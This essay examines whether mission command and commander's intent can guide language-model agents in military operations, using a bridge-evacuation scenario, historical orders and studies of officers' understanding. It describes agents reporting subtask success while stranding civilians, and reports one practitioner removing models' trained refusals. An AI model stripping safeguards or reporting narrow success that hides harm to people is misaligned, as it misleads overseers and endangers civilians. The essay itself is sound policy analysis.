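# Mission command and commander's intent for language-model agents in military operations

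## Mission command and the problem of fragmented AI tasking

Under mission command, a superior tells subordinates the purpose of a military operation and the result wanted, and leaves them to decide how to achieve it. The alternative is for headquarters to prescribe the steps that units must follow. Prussian officers developed mission command in the nineteenth century, and the US Army now teaches it as its official approach. Some officers and researchers propose extending it to artificial intelligence, particularly to agents, which are language models that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Armed forces have begun to plan for many agents working at once on parts of the same job. Proponents hope that agents given the purpose along with their tasks will keep serving it after someone has split the work among them.

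### The doctrine

The standard American definition comes from the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), also known as ADP 6-0. It defines mission command as the Army's approach to command and control that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized ...". Command and control is the older and broader term for a properly designated commander's exercise of authority and direction over the forces under their command. From 2012, the Army used "mission command" for the philosophy, a branch of staff work and the computer systems that supported it. According to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019), this overlap caused enough confusion that the 2019 edition brought back "command and control" and kept "mission command" for the approach alone.

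The idea comes from the German *Auftragstaktik*, literally mission-type tactics. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the US manual gives the year as 1809), reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau began rethinking how to command large armies over wide battlefields. They came to believe that a commander in the field often knew more about the battle than the general staff did, and would respond better if he had the authority to act on that knowledge. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, turned this into a method. He wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders, name the objective, and leave tactical details to their subordinates. He expected no plan to hold with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. After wars against Denmark in 1864, Austria in 1866 and France in 1870,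 the German army wrote the method into its drill regulations of 1888. An officer under this system received a goal, resources and a time limit, and his superiors expected him to act on the situation as he saw it, even if that meant going against earlier instructions.

Ulysses Grant was doing something very similar in America at the time. In April 1864 he wrote to William Sherman that he wanted Joseph Johnston's Confederate army broken up and the enemy's war resources damaged. He asked to see Sherman's plan but said he would "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman replied six days later, restating the purpose in his own terms and concluding that he would have to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else.

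The argument for decentralizing is mostly about who knows what. The U.S. Army holds that war is too chaotic for any plan to cover every possibility. Its manual gives the examples of an enemy behaving unexpectedly, a route becoming impassable, and a unit using up its supplies faster than predicted. In the Army's view, no one person knows enough to make every important decision or works fast enough to keep up with them all, and the leader on the spot often understands the fight better than headquarters does. Moltke argued that constant intervention also overburdens the commander, who takes over other people's work until he has more tasks than he can do.

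Commanders decide how much freedom to give subordinates in each operation, and may change it from one phase to the next. An air assault or a river crossing needs many units to act at the same moment, so the commander directs it tightly, while a pursuit leaves subordinates far more room. The choice also depends on how well trained the subordinates are, how far the commander trusts them, and how legally or ethically ambiguous the situation is. However much authority commanders delegate, they cannot delegate responsibility. They remain accountable for what their subordinates do, and subordinates answer to them for how they use their authority.

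The Army names seven principles that make the approach work:

- Competence: commanders and subordinates know their trade, from schooling, training and experience.
- Mutual trust: people have confidence that they can rely on one another, which they build over time by working together.
- Shared understanding: commander and subordinates have a common grasp of the situation, the purpose and the ways of solving the problem.
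- Commander's intent: a short statement sets out the purpose of the operation and its end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants to exist when it is over.
- Mission orders: orders stress the result and leave the method to the subordinate.
- Disciplined initiative: subordinates have a duty to act on their own judgment, within the intent, when their orders no longer fit.
- Risk acceptance: commanders accept the risk that comes with letting subordinates do so.

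These principles are for people. The same manual says war is a human endeavor that machines or calculations cannot precisely control. Anyone who applies the principles to software is extending the doctrine and has to show that the extension is justified.

### Agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding tools, a memory and a loop of planning and acting. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) describes this loop in a military setting. The model takes in the context and the operator's goal and plans its steps. It then uses its tools, which may be database queries, searches or programs that it writes and runs, and examines the results. If it has not reached the goal, it repeats the loop, with a record of the earlier steps in memory.

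Larger jobs usually go to several agents. An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a goal into subtasks, assigns them to other agents and assembles the results. A sub-agent is an agent that receives one of the subtasks. Davidovic, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, gives the example of a commander who directs a system to maintain air superiority over a sector. The system might work out that it needs to maintain surveillance coverage, identify threats and coordinate interceptions, and might reorder these tasks as soon as a new track appears on radar. Older planning software could do this only with a hierarchy of goals that programmers had written beforehand. A language model can take a new goal in plain words during an operation. If told that a hostage may be in one of several trucks, for example, it can work out what that implies for the cameras.

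In Davidovic's sketch of an agent that merges sensor data, one component reconciles conflicting speed readings. The orchestrating model sends it one sentence of context, to the effect that the system is now tracking trucks away from the power grid. With that context, the component treats a radar reading of 45 miles per hour and a camera reading of 38 as the same truck under different conditions, where a cruder program might have flagged two trucks. The example illustrates the design's flexibility, as Davidovic intends, but it also shows how little a component can know about the operation. This one has only that sentence, its data and whatever the model absorbed in training. Somebody or something decides what to pass on at every hand-off, meaning every point where a goal or task passes from one person or agent to another.

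### What armed forces were building in 2026

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the US Department of Defense, issued a new artificial intelligence strategy. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, the strategy requires the department to become an "AI-first warfighting force" through seven flagship programs called the Pace-Setting Projects. Davidovic quotes the department's plan to unleash the development of agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Within days, the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's office for buying commercial technology, had announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that take orders in plain language.

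Agent Network, one of the seven projects, followed in June. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds, but the system does not select or strike targets autonomously. Many offices are also starting to deploy agents and letting staff build their own, according to an intelligence security official cited in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The official said that keeping track of how each agent performs is a major challenge.

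Lawrence (2026) reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* that by October an Army Cyber Command task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, with agents in its separate roles, including network analyst.

The agents the department has publicly announced mostly search, analyze and advise, and a plan for a team of agents does not show that the team is in use. Davidovic, who expects much wider use, acknowledges that it is unclear how far systems for merging battlefield data have progressed. But the step from advising to acting can be short. The Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* lists predicting shortages of fuel, supplies and munitions among the possible jobs for agents, and an agent that predicts a fuel shortage would be an obvious choice to prevent it.

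### Fragmentation: the bridge example

In an invented case, a brigade has orders to keep a bridge open for 48 hours so that civilians can leave a town by bus, and to slow an enemy advance during that time. The commander gives the job to an orchestrator, which breaks it into subtasks. It assigns a jamming agent, which controls transmitters that drown out radio signals, to disrupt enemy communications on the approach road. It assigns a fuel agent to keep the army's trucks running. The jamming agent finds enemy traffic on a radio band and blocks the band, which the bus dispatchers also use. The fuel agent finds a stock of diesel near the bridge and sends it to the trucks, although it was meant for the buses. Both agents report success, but the buses have stopped running.

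Both reports are true. The enemy's radios are silent, the trucks have fuel, and neither agent has broken down or disobeyed. But neither agent's subtask was the evacuation itself. This is fragmentation, in which a task is split so finely that each part is judged on its own and nobody judges the whole. Judging the whole may be the orchestrator's job, since it received the original goal, but it gets back two reports of success. If it compares each report with the wording of the subtask, it will find nothing wrong.

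Human staffs fragment their work too, and a signals officer and a fuel officer could make these same two mistakes between them. But they have probably sat through the same briefing, they can overhear each other, and either of them may look out of a window and see a line of buses that isn't moving. A sub-agent may have no equivalent safeguards unless someone builds them. A person also has less time to catch the error. *The Evolution of the Loop* (Giordano and Annett, 2026), published on a US Army blog, uses the term "cognitive compression" for the shrinking interval between sensing and acting, which makes it harder for a human to intervene meaningfully. Requiring an officer to approve every subtask would protect the buses but lose the speed that made agents attractive.

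Another answer is to write better orders. The commander could forbid the jamming agent to jam the dispatchers' band and the fuel agent to take the buses' diesel. This would work, and it is probably the best way to handle dangers that someone has foreseen, but a list of prohibitions can't cover what its writer didn't think of. The writer might overlook the one tow truck that can clear a broken-down bus off the bridge, the drivers' need for sleep, or the military convoy that another agent has routed across at the hour when most families are leaving. Moltke made much the same complaint about detailed plans.

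### The proposed remedy and its six premises

Mission command suggests a different remedy, which is to tell every agent the purpose of the operation. In the milder of two ways to connect AI with the doctrine, software helps human commanders practice mission command among themselves. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an article from the US Army War College, argues for this version, in which AI condenses large volumes of battlefield information and frontline commanders keep their autonomy. The bolder version, which is the one at issue here, treats the agents themselves as subordinates.

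Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, states the bolder version most bluntly. He wants the US military to organize agents under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and direct them by intent, which he says he has done since 2023. He runs dozens of agents on home computers in a Maryland basement, where they look for underpriced AI hardware within his intent, even when he is out of reach. He writes that he knows agents can receive intent because he failed at giving it, refined it and eventually learned how. That is some evidence, but it is one enthusiast's account of a hobby in which a misunderstanding presumably leads to a bad purchase. Nichols also concedes that agents, unlike human subordinates, do not become answerable when a superior appoints them, so the commander must own every authority and every risk. He cites ADP 6-0 for this, using a file numbered differently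 from the 2019 release. The file may be a newer edition or a reissue, but the 2019 text already contains the rule that commanders keep the responsibility.

Davidovic draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same abilities. Agents are useful on the battlefield because they take initiative and interpret what people want from them, but Davidovic argues that this is also how they push human judgment out of the parts of the kill chain where they operate. In Davidovic's view, some agents, including those that merge data and manage battles in lethal settings, cannot be justified there for the foreseeable future. Giordano and Annett stand between the two. They regard mission command as part of the Army's identity and want to reconcile it with decisions at machine speed. Commanders would direct people and machines together, while intent and moral accountability would stay with humans.

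In the bridge case, the remedy is for the commander to write two or three sentences saying that civilians must be able to leave by bus for the next 48 hours, and that the brigade is slowing the enemy to make that possible. Each agent would receive these sentences along with its subtask. When the jamming agent found the dispatchers talking on the band, it would choose other means or ask. The fuel agent would leave the diesel where it was. Six conditions must hold for this to work as a general method, and not just in a case where we already know the problem.

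1. A short statement can carry what matters. The commander's few sentences must be enough to settle conflicts that the commander did not think of, since a statement that named them all would be the list of prohibitions over again.

2. The commander can give the statement to agents, and it reaches each one intact. The commander speaks to the orchestrator and may never address the fuel agent at all. If "keep the buses running" turns into "support movement across the bridge" on the way down, army trucks count as movement, and the diesel goes to them as before.

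3. Agents understand the statement as a trained subordinate would. A fuel officer who hears that civilians are leaving by bus knows, without any instruction on the point, that the buses will need diesel tomorrow as well as today, and that frightened families will not wait quietly at the roadside for a day while somebody finds more.

4. Agents depart from their tasks when the intent requires it, and only then. Both halves are necessary. A jamming agent that blocks the dispatchers because its subtask told it to block that band has failed the civilians. So has one that shuts down all its transmitters because some civilian somewhere might own a radio, if the enemy then reaches the bridge in the thirtieth hour.

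5. The commander can know this beforehand. Once the buses have stopped, the commander knows very well that the fuel agent misunderstood, but by then the knowledge is of little use. The level of control has to be chosen at the start, and without some way of finding out in advance what an agent has grasped, the choice is a guess.

6. Parts that follow one intent add up to judgment of the whole. Suppose that every agent understands the purpose perfectly and allows the buses only a small delay for the sake of slowing the enemy. The jamming costs the dispatchers ten minutes an hour, the fuel agent borrows a tenth of the diesel, a third agent closes one lane for military traffic. Each concession is reasonable. Together they may leave several hundred people on the wrong side of the river when the 48 hours are up.

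The argument needs all six premises. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would hold together only a little more than half the time. Their independence is doubtful, though, since a more capable model would probably be better at all three of passing the intent on, understanding it and acting on it. A brigade that uses agents might also reasonably ask only that giving them the intent do better than giving them subtasks alone, and for that purpose a remedy that works most of the time could be well worth having.

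However, the consequences depend on which premise fails. If the statement is too vague or is lost before it reaches the agents, the brigade is roughly where it would have been without it: both agents complete their tasks, but there are no buses. An agent that misreads the purpose and is allowed to depart from its orders is more dangerous, because it may take actions that no one ordered and no one is watching for.

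## Commander's intent: what it says, what it leaves unsaid and how well people receive it

Officers were stating what they wanted in a few sentences long before anyone thought of giving such statements to software. Their record is the obvious place to test the first premise, that a short statement can settle conflicts its writer did not foresee.

### The parts of an intent statement

The U.S. Army takes its definition of commander's intent from the doctrine it shares with the other American services. The intent is a "clear and concise expression" of the operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. It should help subordinate and supporting commanders achieve that end state "without further orders, even when the operation does not unfold as planned". Staffs base their plans on it, and during the operation it sets the limits within which subordinates may use their initiative.

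Commanders choose the format of their intent, which may include a purpose, key tasks and an end state. The purpose should be broader than the reason given in the unit's own mission, because it ties the operation to what higher headquarters is trying to do. Key tasks are what the force as a whole, rather than any particular unit, must do to succeed, such as holding a piece of ground or having a certain effect on the enemy. The commander states the purpose of each task so that a subordinate whose plan has collapsed can tell which efforts still matter. The end state describes how the commander's own force should stand in relation to the enemy, the ground and the civilians when the operation ends.

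The Army wants a commander's intent to be short enough for soldiers two levels down to remember, and anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders write it themselves and deliver it in person when they can, so that people can ask what they mean. Each statement also fits within the intent of the commanders one and two levels up. A brigade commander, for example, writes within the intent of the division and corps commanders.

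For the bridge, the brigade commander might write this:

> Division is getting the civilians out of the town before the fighting reaches it. We are holding the bridge so that they can leave, and slowing the enemy to give them time. Keep the bridge fit for buses to cross day and night. Keep the enemy's guns out of range of the bridge so that the drivers go on driving. In 48 hours, everyone who wants to leave is across the river, the enemy has not reached the bridge, and the brigade can still fight.

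The purpose takes up two sentences, the key tasks two more, and the end state the last. People often confuse the intent with several other texts that go out with an order.

| Text | What it gives | For the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | The unit's own task and the reason for it | Hold the bridge for 48 hours so that civilians can leave by bus |
| Concept of operations | How the commander means to use the force | One battalion delays the enemy on the approach road while another guards the crossing |
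| Commander's intent | The wider purpose and the result | The paragraph above |
| Detailed order | The steps | Jam this radio band for the first twenty minutes of every hour |
| Rules of engagement | When and how soldiers may use force | Do not fire on vehicles on the bridge unless they fire first |

The concept of operations and the detailed orders under it go out of date as soon as the enemy takes another road, but the intent should outlast them. Pigeau and McCann, in *Re-Conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002), class rules of engagement with standard procedures and equipment as means of control, which regulate how soldiers may pursue an objective. A unit can follow every rule of engagement and still defeat the purpose of the operation, as the fuel agent did when it took the buses' diesel without using a weapon.

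Rolls, an infantry officer, argues in *Commander's Intent Redux* (2025) that the Canadian Army should drop the separate paragraph on commander's intent. Canadian doctrine had no such paragraph as late as 1991 and required one by 2007, and Rolls thinks the addition has mostly made orders longer. He also disputes a popular piece of evidence for the paragraph. Field Marshal William Slim, who led the British Fourteenth Army in Burma, said that he left the writing of orders to others but always drafted the intention himself, and the U.S. Army prints the remark at the head of its own passage on intent. According to Rolls, the paragraph Slim wrote was what officers now call the mission statement.

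Rolls would put a clear purpose there and attach another to each subordinate's task. In his model order, one company seizes a crossing point so that a neighboring battalion can pass through it. An earlier critic, Jon Cox, replied that fixed guidance of this sort would limit commanders' flexibility and that the real problem was bad writing. The disagreement is about layout, since Rolls still wants leaders to understand the purpose two levels above them and, if anything, expects it to be stated in fewer words. His format might suit agents well, because a sub-agent that receives only its own subtask would at least receive a reason with it.

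### Explicit and implicit intent

The sample paragraph would probably have saved the buses, even though the commander doesn't mention radios or fuel in it. The reader has to know that dispatchers need radios and buses need fuel, and then infer that the commander would care.

In *Establishing Common Intent*, a chapter of *The Operational Art*, the same two Canadian defense scientists, Pigeau and McCann (2006), define intent as an aim together with all its connotations. Explicit intent is the part the commander states. Their theory centers on implicit intent, the part the commander leaves out to save time and expects subordinates to understand anyway. Subordinates have learned it from training, exercises under this commander, their profession and the society they grew up in. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, reports that the pair compare intent to an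 iceberg, with the explicit part above the water.

Pigeau and McCann explain why this works. Any open-ended military problem has infinitely many possible solutions, most of them illegal, unethical or unprofessional. Shared principles rule those out before the commander has spoken. The commander's intent then narrows the remaining options, usually leaving several good solutions. If subordinates do not share the principles, the commander also has to explain what not to do, and Pigeau and McCann warn that this can take a very long time because unacceptable solutions greatly outnumber acceptable ones. An intent statement can be short only because its readers have already ruled out nearly everything that a list of prohibitions would have to contain.

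In the bridge paragraph, the commander leaves at least the following unsaid:

- Buses have to come back. An empty bus driving toward the town is part of the evacuation, and a reader who holds it up to let army trucks through has cost the next load of passengers their ride.
- The brigade must not hide behind the civilians. If the enemy holds fire while buses are crossing, someone could slip ammunition trucks in among them, which would protect the trucks and agree with every sentence of the paragraph. The law of war forbids it, and a trained officer would not need telling.
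- An hour has a price. The commander puts the evacuation first but does not say how many soldiers to risk for one more hour of it.
- The 48 hours may be a limit or an estimate. If two hundred people are still waiting at hour 47, a battalion commander who has worked for this superior for a year will have a fair idea which.
- Somebody has plans for the bridge. Division may want to counterattack across it next week or to blow it up, and the commander has not told the brigade which.

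A newcomer could work out the return journeys and could read the law of war in a manual. The plan for the bridge is in an order at division headquarters. But nobody can look up how much this commander would sacrifice to gain an hour, so people learn it by working for the commander or by asking.

Pigeau and McCann argue that besides knowledge, subordinates need reasoning ability comparable to the commander's, to solve new problems when the commander is out of reach, and comparable commitment, because interpreting someone's intent takes effort. A subordinate without that commitment can feign ignorance and carry out only the letter of the intent, as workers do when they work to rule. Pigeau and McCann consider complete common intent, in which commander and subordinates want the same thing and see the same way to it, "probably impossible", since it would take a unit of clones of the commander.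 Sub-agents that all run on one model are closer to being clones than the members of any human unit, but they are copies of each other rather than of the commander.

The less of this a commander can count on, the more he or she has to spell out. In a study that Pigeau and McCann describe, Peder Beausang asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior officers who had commanded coalitions to graph the effort they put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew a high line for the first four to six months and then a marked fall. Pigeau and McCann suppose that the commanders had become confident that people were reading them correctly. This is plausible, but the graphs show how much effort the commanders remembered making and don't measure what anyone understood.

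Pigeau and McCann's theory of common intent is about people. Their 2002 article starts from the assumption that "only humans command", on the grounds that only humans have the necessary creativity and will and can accept responsibility. Applying common intent to agents extends the idea beyond the use they intended.

### Three orders and what their readers had to know

The U.S. Army presents Grant's letter to Sherman of April 4, 1864, as a model of clear intent, and prints the few lines in which Grant gives Sherman his task and leaves him free to carry it out. The full letter, which appears in *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant*, is more than five hundred words long. Sherman's task takes up one sentence of 37 words. Most of the rest is about what others will do. Grant explains that Nathaniel Banks will move on Mobile, Benjamin Butler on Richmond from the south, and Grant himself against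 Robert E. Lee's army in Virginia. He expects little of Franz Sigel in western Virginia, but writes that Sigel can at least "hold a leg while some one else skins". Grant also gives troop numbers and the date by which he wants to be ready.

Grant's letters arrived in Nashville on the night of April 9, according to dispatches reprinted in *Today in History*, and Sherman answered the next day. He promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops elsewhere, which Grant's letter had not asked him to do. Grant's later report on the campaign does list among Sherman's instructions that he should follow Johnston if Johnston tried to join Lee, so the two men may have settled the point in conversation. Sherman could also have worked it out from Grant's plan for every army to move at once. The previous September, the Confederates had sent two of Lee's divisions by rail to fight in Georgia, and Sherman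 had spent the autumn helping to repair the damage, so he had reason to understand that the plan was meant to prevent such transfers.

Grant explained the brevity by saying that he had "talked over with him the plans of the campaign" and was satisfied that Sherman understood them. Sherman had also talked with his three army commanders. In *Memoirs of General William T. Sherman*, he recalls that they met at Chattanooga in late March and "conversed freely and frankly". They all already knew that they would have to move against Johnston, who was thirty miles away. Sherman therefore learned very little that was new from the famous sentence about breaking up Johnston's army.

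Grant gave more detailed instructions to men he knew less well. He first met Butler that spring, and asked for his views before giving him any orders. He then told Butler in writing where to land and which bank of the James River to keep close to, and ordered him to entrench as soon as he landed. He also wanted to see every order that Butler issued under these instructions. The detail was also partly due to the need for closer coordination, since Butler's army had to join up with Grant's outside Richmond. The campaign failed despite the extra detail, as the Confederates soon penned Butler in on a neck of land between two rivers.

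A notorious misreading of a British order came ten years earlier, at Balaclava in the Crimea, even though the order stated its purpose. On October 25, 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, watched from high ground as Russian troops seemed about to remove guns they had captured on a nearby ridge. He sent Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry in the valley below, a written order to advance rapidly to the front, follow the enemy and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". Lucan could not see the captured guns from the valley. He asked Captain Louis Nolan, who had brought the order, which guns Raglan meant, and by most accounts Nolan flung out an arm toward the Russian battery at the far end of the valley. Lucan sent the Light Brigade against it. Some 670 men rode down the valley under fire from three sides, and more than a hundred died.

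To read the order correctly, Lucan had to know what Raglan could see from the hill. Without that, he had two clues. Earlier that morning Raglan had told the cavalry to take any opportunity to recover the heights, and anyone who compared the two orders would have looked up at the ridge. The second clue was the order's stated purpose of stopping the enemy from carrying away guns, because a battery standing in its own firing position is not carrying any away. But Lucan could see nothing that fit that purpose. In the bridge case, an agent that receives the commander's paragraph and a feed from one radio receiver may be in much the same position.

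At Gettysburg on July 1, 1863, Lee gave Richard Ewell an order with two conflicting purposes. Lee wanted Cemetery Hill, where beaten Union troops were rallying. According to his own report, he told Ewell to take it "if he found it practicable", but to avoid a general engagement until the rest of the army arrived. Ewell decided not to attack. The Union army kept the hill and won the battle over the next two days.

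Ewell may not have been at fault. His men were tired, one of his divisions had not arrived, he had a report of enemy troops on his flank, and historians still argue over whether an attack would have succeeded. But the order left him to guess how much Lee wanted the hill and how much Lee feared a battle. Stonewall Jackson had led the corps until his death that May, and many historians think that after a year of Lee's orders he would have taken "if practicable" as a polite way of telling him to attack. Ewell had commanded the corps for about a month and took the phrase as a real condition. The bridge paragraph similarly omits how much an hour is worth to the commander.

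All three cases are famous because of how they turned out, which makes them a poor guide to how often intent gets through.

### How well intent passes between officers

A few researchers have studied commander's intent through exercises and surveys, and some of the problems lie in how the intent is written. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements from exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. According to Stewart, only eight gave any higher-level goals, although American practice required commanders to understand the plan two levels up. More than a third of the content described the plan, which the officers had already set out elsewhere in the same order. Klein suspected that the setting was partly responsible, because nobody played the division and so there was little higher purpose to pass on. Rolls gives a slightly lower share of statements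 with a purpose, 19 percent, and reports that the statements ranged from 21 to 484 words.

In *Commander's Intent*, US Army captain Dotterer describes the same habit at another training center. Company commanders observed there often issued such long guidance as their intent that the line between the intent and the concept of operations blurred.

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught behavioral science at West Point, tested whether company commanders would act as their battalion commanders expected. Four battalion commanders and their staffs wrote orders, including statements of intent, for a defensive battle. Sixteen company commanders turned these into their own orders and briefed them back. Shattuck then changed the situation twice. In one update, something blocked the company from completing its task, though it could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, the company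 had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. He asked the company commanders what they would do and each battalion commander what he expected them to do, then had the battalion commanders compare the answers.

The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of the 32 cases, or 53 percent. Shattuck then rejected six of the 17, which left 11 of 32, or 34 percent. In three of the rejected cases, the company commander had misread the information and reached the right answer by accident. In the other three, the company commander had chosen something substantially different, but the battalion commander had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

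Stewart makes a good objection to the scoring. The battalion commanders judged whether their subordinates had picked the same course of action as they had, but the point of commander's intent is to allow more than one. An officer who was thinking along the right lines had arguably done what mission command requires. If we restore the three cases that Shattuck discounted for differing from the commander's answer, and discount only the accidents, the rate is 14 of 32, or 44 percent. Some of the 15 outright mismatches may also have been within the intent, but nobody knows how many, because nobody asked the battalion commanders.

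The company commanders had worked for their superiors for between a week and 21 months, and those with more time did not visibly do better. With sixteen people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it does not support the idea that acquaintance alone fills in the implicit part of the intent. No group of company commanders received their tasks without a statement of intent, so the match rate does not show how much the statement helped. The company commanders who matched did tend to refer to it, and those who did not match generally ignored it. Some of these waited for more information, and others stuck to their assigned mission after an event elsewhere had endangered the larger aim. In some cases the two levels of command meant different things by a standard term such as "delay".

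Stewart had earlier reviewed eight studies of this kind for *Command Intent*, a book edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008). The largest took place during a multinational exercise with a headquarters spread over several countries. More than a hundred staff members read short statements about what the commander wanted and marked each one true or false. They were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, and did not improve over the four days of measurement. Staff in countries where English is not the main language did significantly worse but were just as confident. The teams closest to the commander in the organization did best, chiefly because they were better at spotting the false statements. Stewart suggests this is because commanders mostly write down what they want, so readers have to draw on the implicit part of the intent to recognize what the commander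 does not want.

Other results in the same review point to errors that a commander could easily miss. In an Australian exercise, three subordinate commanders largely agreed on how to respond to an event, but their superior intended a different response. Comparing the subordinates' answers only with each other would not have revealed the problem. In an American and Singaporean experiment, the researchers expected teams with more sophisticated command software to understand the intent better, but those teams did worse than the ones with basic tools.

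Armies also disagree about what the statement is for. Stewart borrows a distinction from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two scholars of command. In a "problem bounding" army, commanders set limits and let subordinates find any solution within them. In a "problem solving" army, they give guidance that should lead subordinates to a particular solution. Alberts and Hayes put the British in the first group and the Americans, since the Second World War, in the second. They estimate that British directives often contain a third as much detail as American ones.

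Some survey evidence supports this. One researcher asked 30 British and 30 American army officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 percent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 percent chose the intent and the rest split about evenly between the task and the purpose. British and Australian officers in other surveys also gave the higher purpose a much higher rank than it had in Klein's American statements, but that comparison is between what some officers said they valued and what others wrote under exercise conditions. Stewart himself calls the evidence inconclusive, and it is now old.

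The American general Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander during the Kosovo campaign, wrote of mission command that the US military "has always aspired to this model, but has seldom seemed to attain it". Another general, with long experience of multinational command, told British researchers that using mission command with people who do not really understand it is likely to end in chaos. He said coalitions therefore tend to fall back on detailed orders.

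The U.S. Army concedes part of this in the introduction to its 2019 manual. After 2012, it says, different groups of leaders came to expect different things of mission command, both in operations and in garrison. The Army blames its own overlapping uses of the term, a milder diagnosis than Clark's.

### What to compare agents with

The first premise holds only in a weaker form. A few sentences of intent can settle conflicts the commander did not foresee if the reader already knows most of what the commander left out and can see enough of the situation to apply the intent. People who meet those conditions still often get it wrong.

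It would therefore be unfair to reject agents because they fall short of Sherman. About half of Shattuck's company commanders, or two thirds on his stricter count, would have failed a test that required them to choose exactly what the commander would have chosen. Three of the researchers in the review that Stouffer and Farley published proposed a looser test, which asks the commander only whether a subordinate's orders use the available forces to best serve the intent. They had not yet tried it. For the bridge, one could give the same paragraph and the same bad news to a group of officers and a group of agents, then ask the commander that question about each answer without revealing who wrote it. A third group should receive the task alone, to show how much the intent helped.

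Even if agents and officers scored equally, the two groups would not be interchangeable. The officers who misread the intent in Shattuck's experiment did so for various reasons, and in a real battalion one of them might have noticed another's mistake. If sixteen agents are copies of one model that takes "everyone who wants to leave" to mean everyone who has reached the bus stop by nightfall, all sixteen may leave the same people behind.

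## Ways of giving commander's intent to agents

Some of the systems that officers and engineers have proposed give the agent the commander's own paragraph, which it can misread. Many others turn the paragraph into a list of tasks, into scores and conditions for a planning program, or into limits in the software that governs what the agent can do. All of these designs are meant to satisfy the first half of the second premise, that a commander can give an intent to a machine.

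Some of this work also uses "intent" more narrowly than doctrine does. The U.S. Army's *Mission command on semi automatic* uses "command by intent" for the highest level of autonomy, in which programmers supply only an objective, such as patrolling and securing an area, and the system works out the steps. This leaves the machine free to choose its method but doesn't give it the reason for the objective. A patrol robot ordered to secure a bridge could close it to buses, even if the purpose of securing it was to keep them running.

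### Plain language

The simplest design is to put the commander's paragraph into the agent's instructions. A language-model agent works from a block of text that usually describes its role, its task, its tools and its rules. The model reads this text each time it plans a step, along with the latest results from its tools. For the bridge, the fuel agent's instructions might be:

> You allocate fuel for the brigade. Keep the army's trucks running. You may move any stock that the brigade controls. The commander's intent for the whole operation follows.

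The paragraph about the civilians and the buses would come next, unchanged. The agent then has everything the commander wrote, including the reason for holding the bridge, and can apply it to unplanned events. For anything the commander left unsaid, it has only what the model picked up in training. The staff can't tell from the text how the model will prioritize the trucks and the buses when there isn't enough diesel for both.

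This is roughly how Nichols runs the agents in his basement. He argues that the military is well prepared for this because it already writes commander's intent, mission orders and concepts of operations, which set out in advance when to abort and how much risk to accept. Besides written instructions, he uses guardrails, kill switches and limits on the tools his models can use. He doesn't publish his orders, so readers can't compare the wording that failed with the wording that eventually worked.

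Nichols proposes a trial in which half a dozen officers each command a unit of agents for a year, on real missions, with ten people per unit. Five of the ten would be noncommissioned officers who "turn intent into standards and mission execution", and a lawyer would set boundaries before each mission. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record every mission order, every task given to an agent and every human intervention, which would let someone compare what the commander wrote with what the agents did.

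Nichols removes some of the refusals that a model's makers have trained into it, then tests the model again because the procedure is imprecise. This could make plain language a less reliable way to give intent, because the model may no longer rule out some of the unacceptable options that a short statement of intent doesn't mention.

Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could use plain language to give a swarm of drones an objective, a wider purpose, limits and preferences, as long as the soldier and the algorithm share "contextual reference points". They want the Army to collect these as data from sources such as exercises and wargames, much as officers have long acquired theirs by studying the same battles. In the bridge example, the data might include earlier evacuations in which the buses ran out of fuel. The data would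 help less in judging how many soldiers this particular commander would risk for another hour.

The Pentagon has put far more money behind plain language, with a $100 million orchestrator prize. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) launched the contest on January 13 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office for drone warfare. They asked for software that can translate a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by a fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the group's director, said people should command through plain language "that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". He did not list the reason for the operation, though a commander could presumably add it.

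The contest was to last six months and have five phases, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Any company that failed a phase would be eliminated. The contest would begin with software and move on to real-world testing, and the later phases would include finding targets and eventually engaging them.

The entrants differ over how much of the job a language model should do. Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI are reportedly working together on the entire project. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. Several defense officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translation. Google withdrew on February 11 after an internal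 ethics review, even though its submission had succeeded, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

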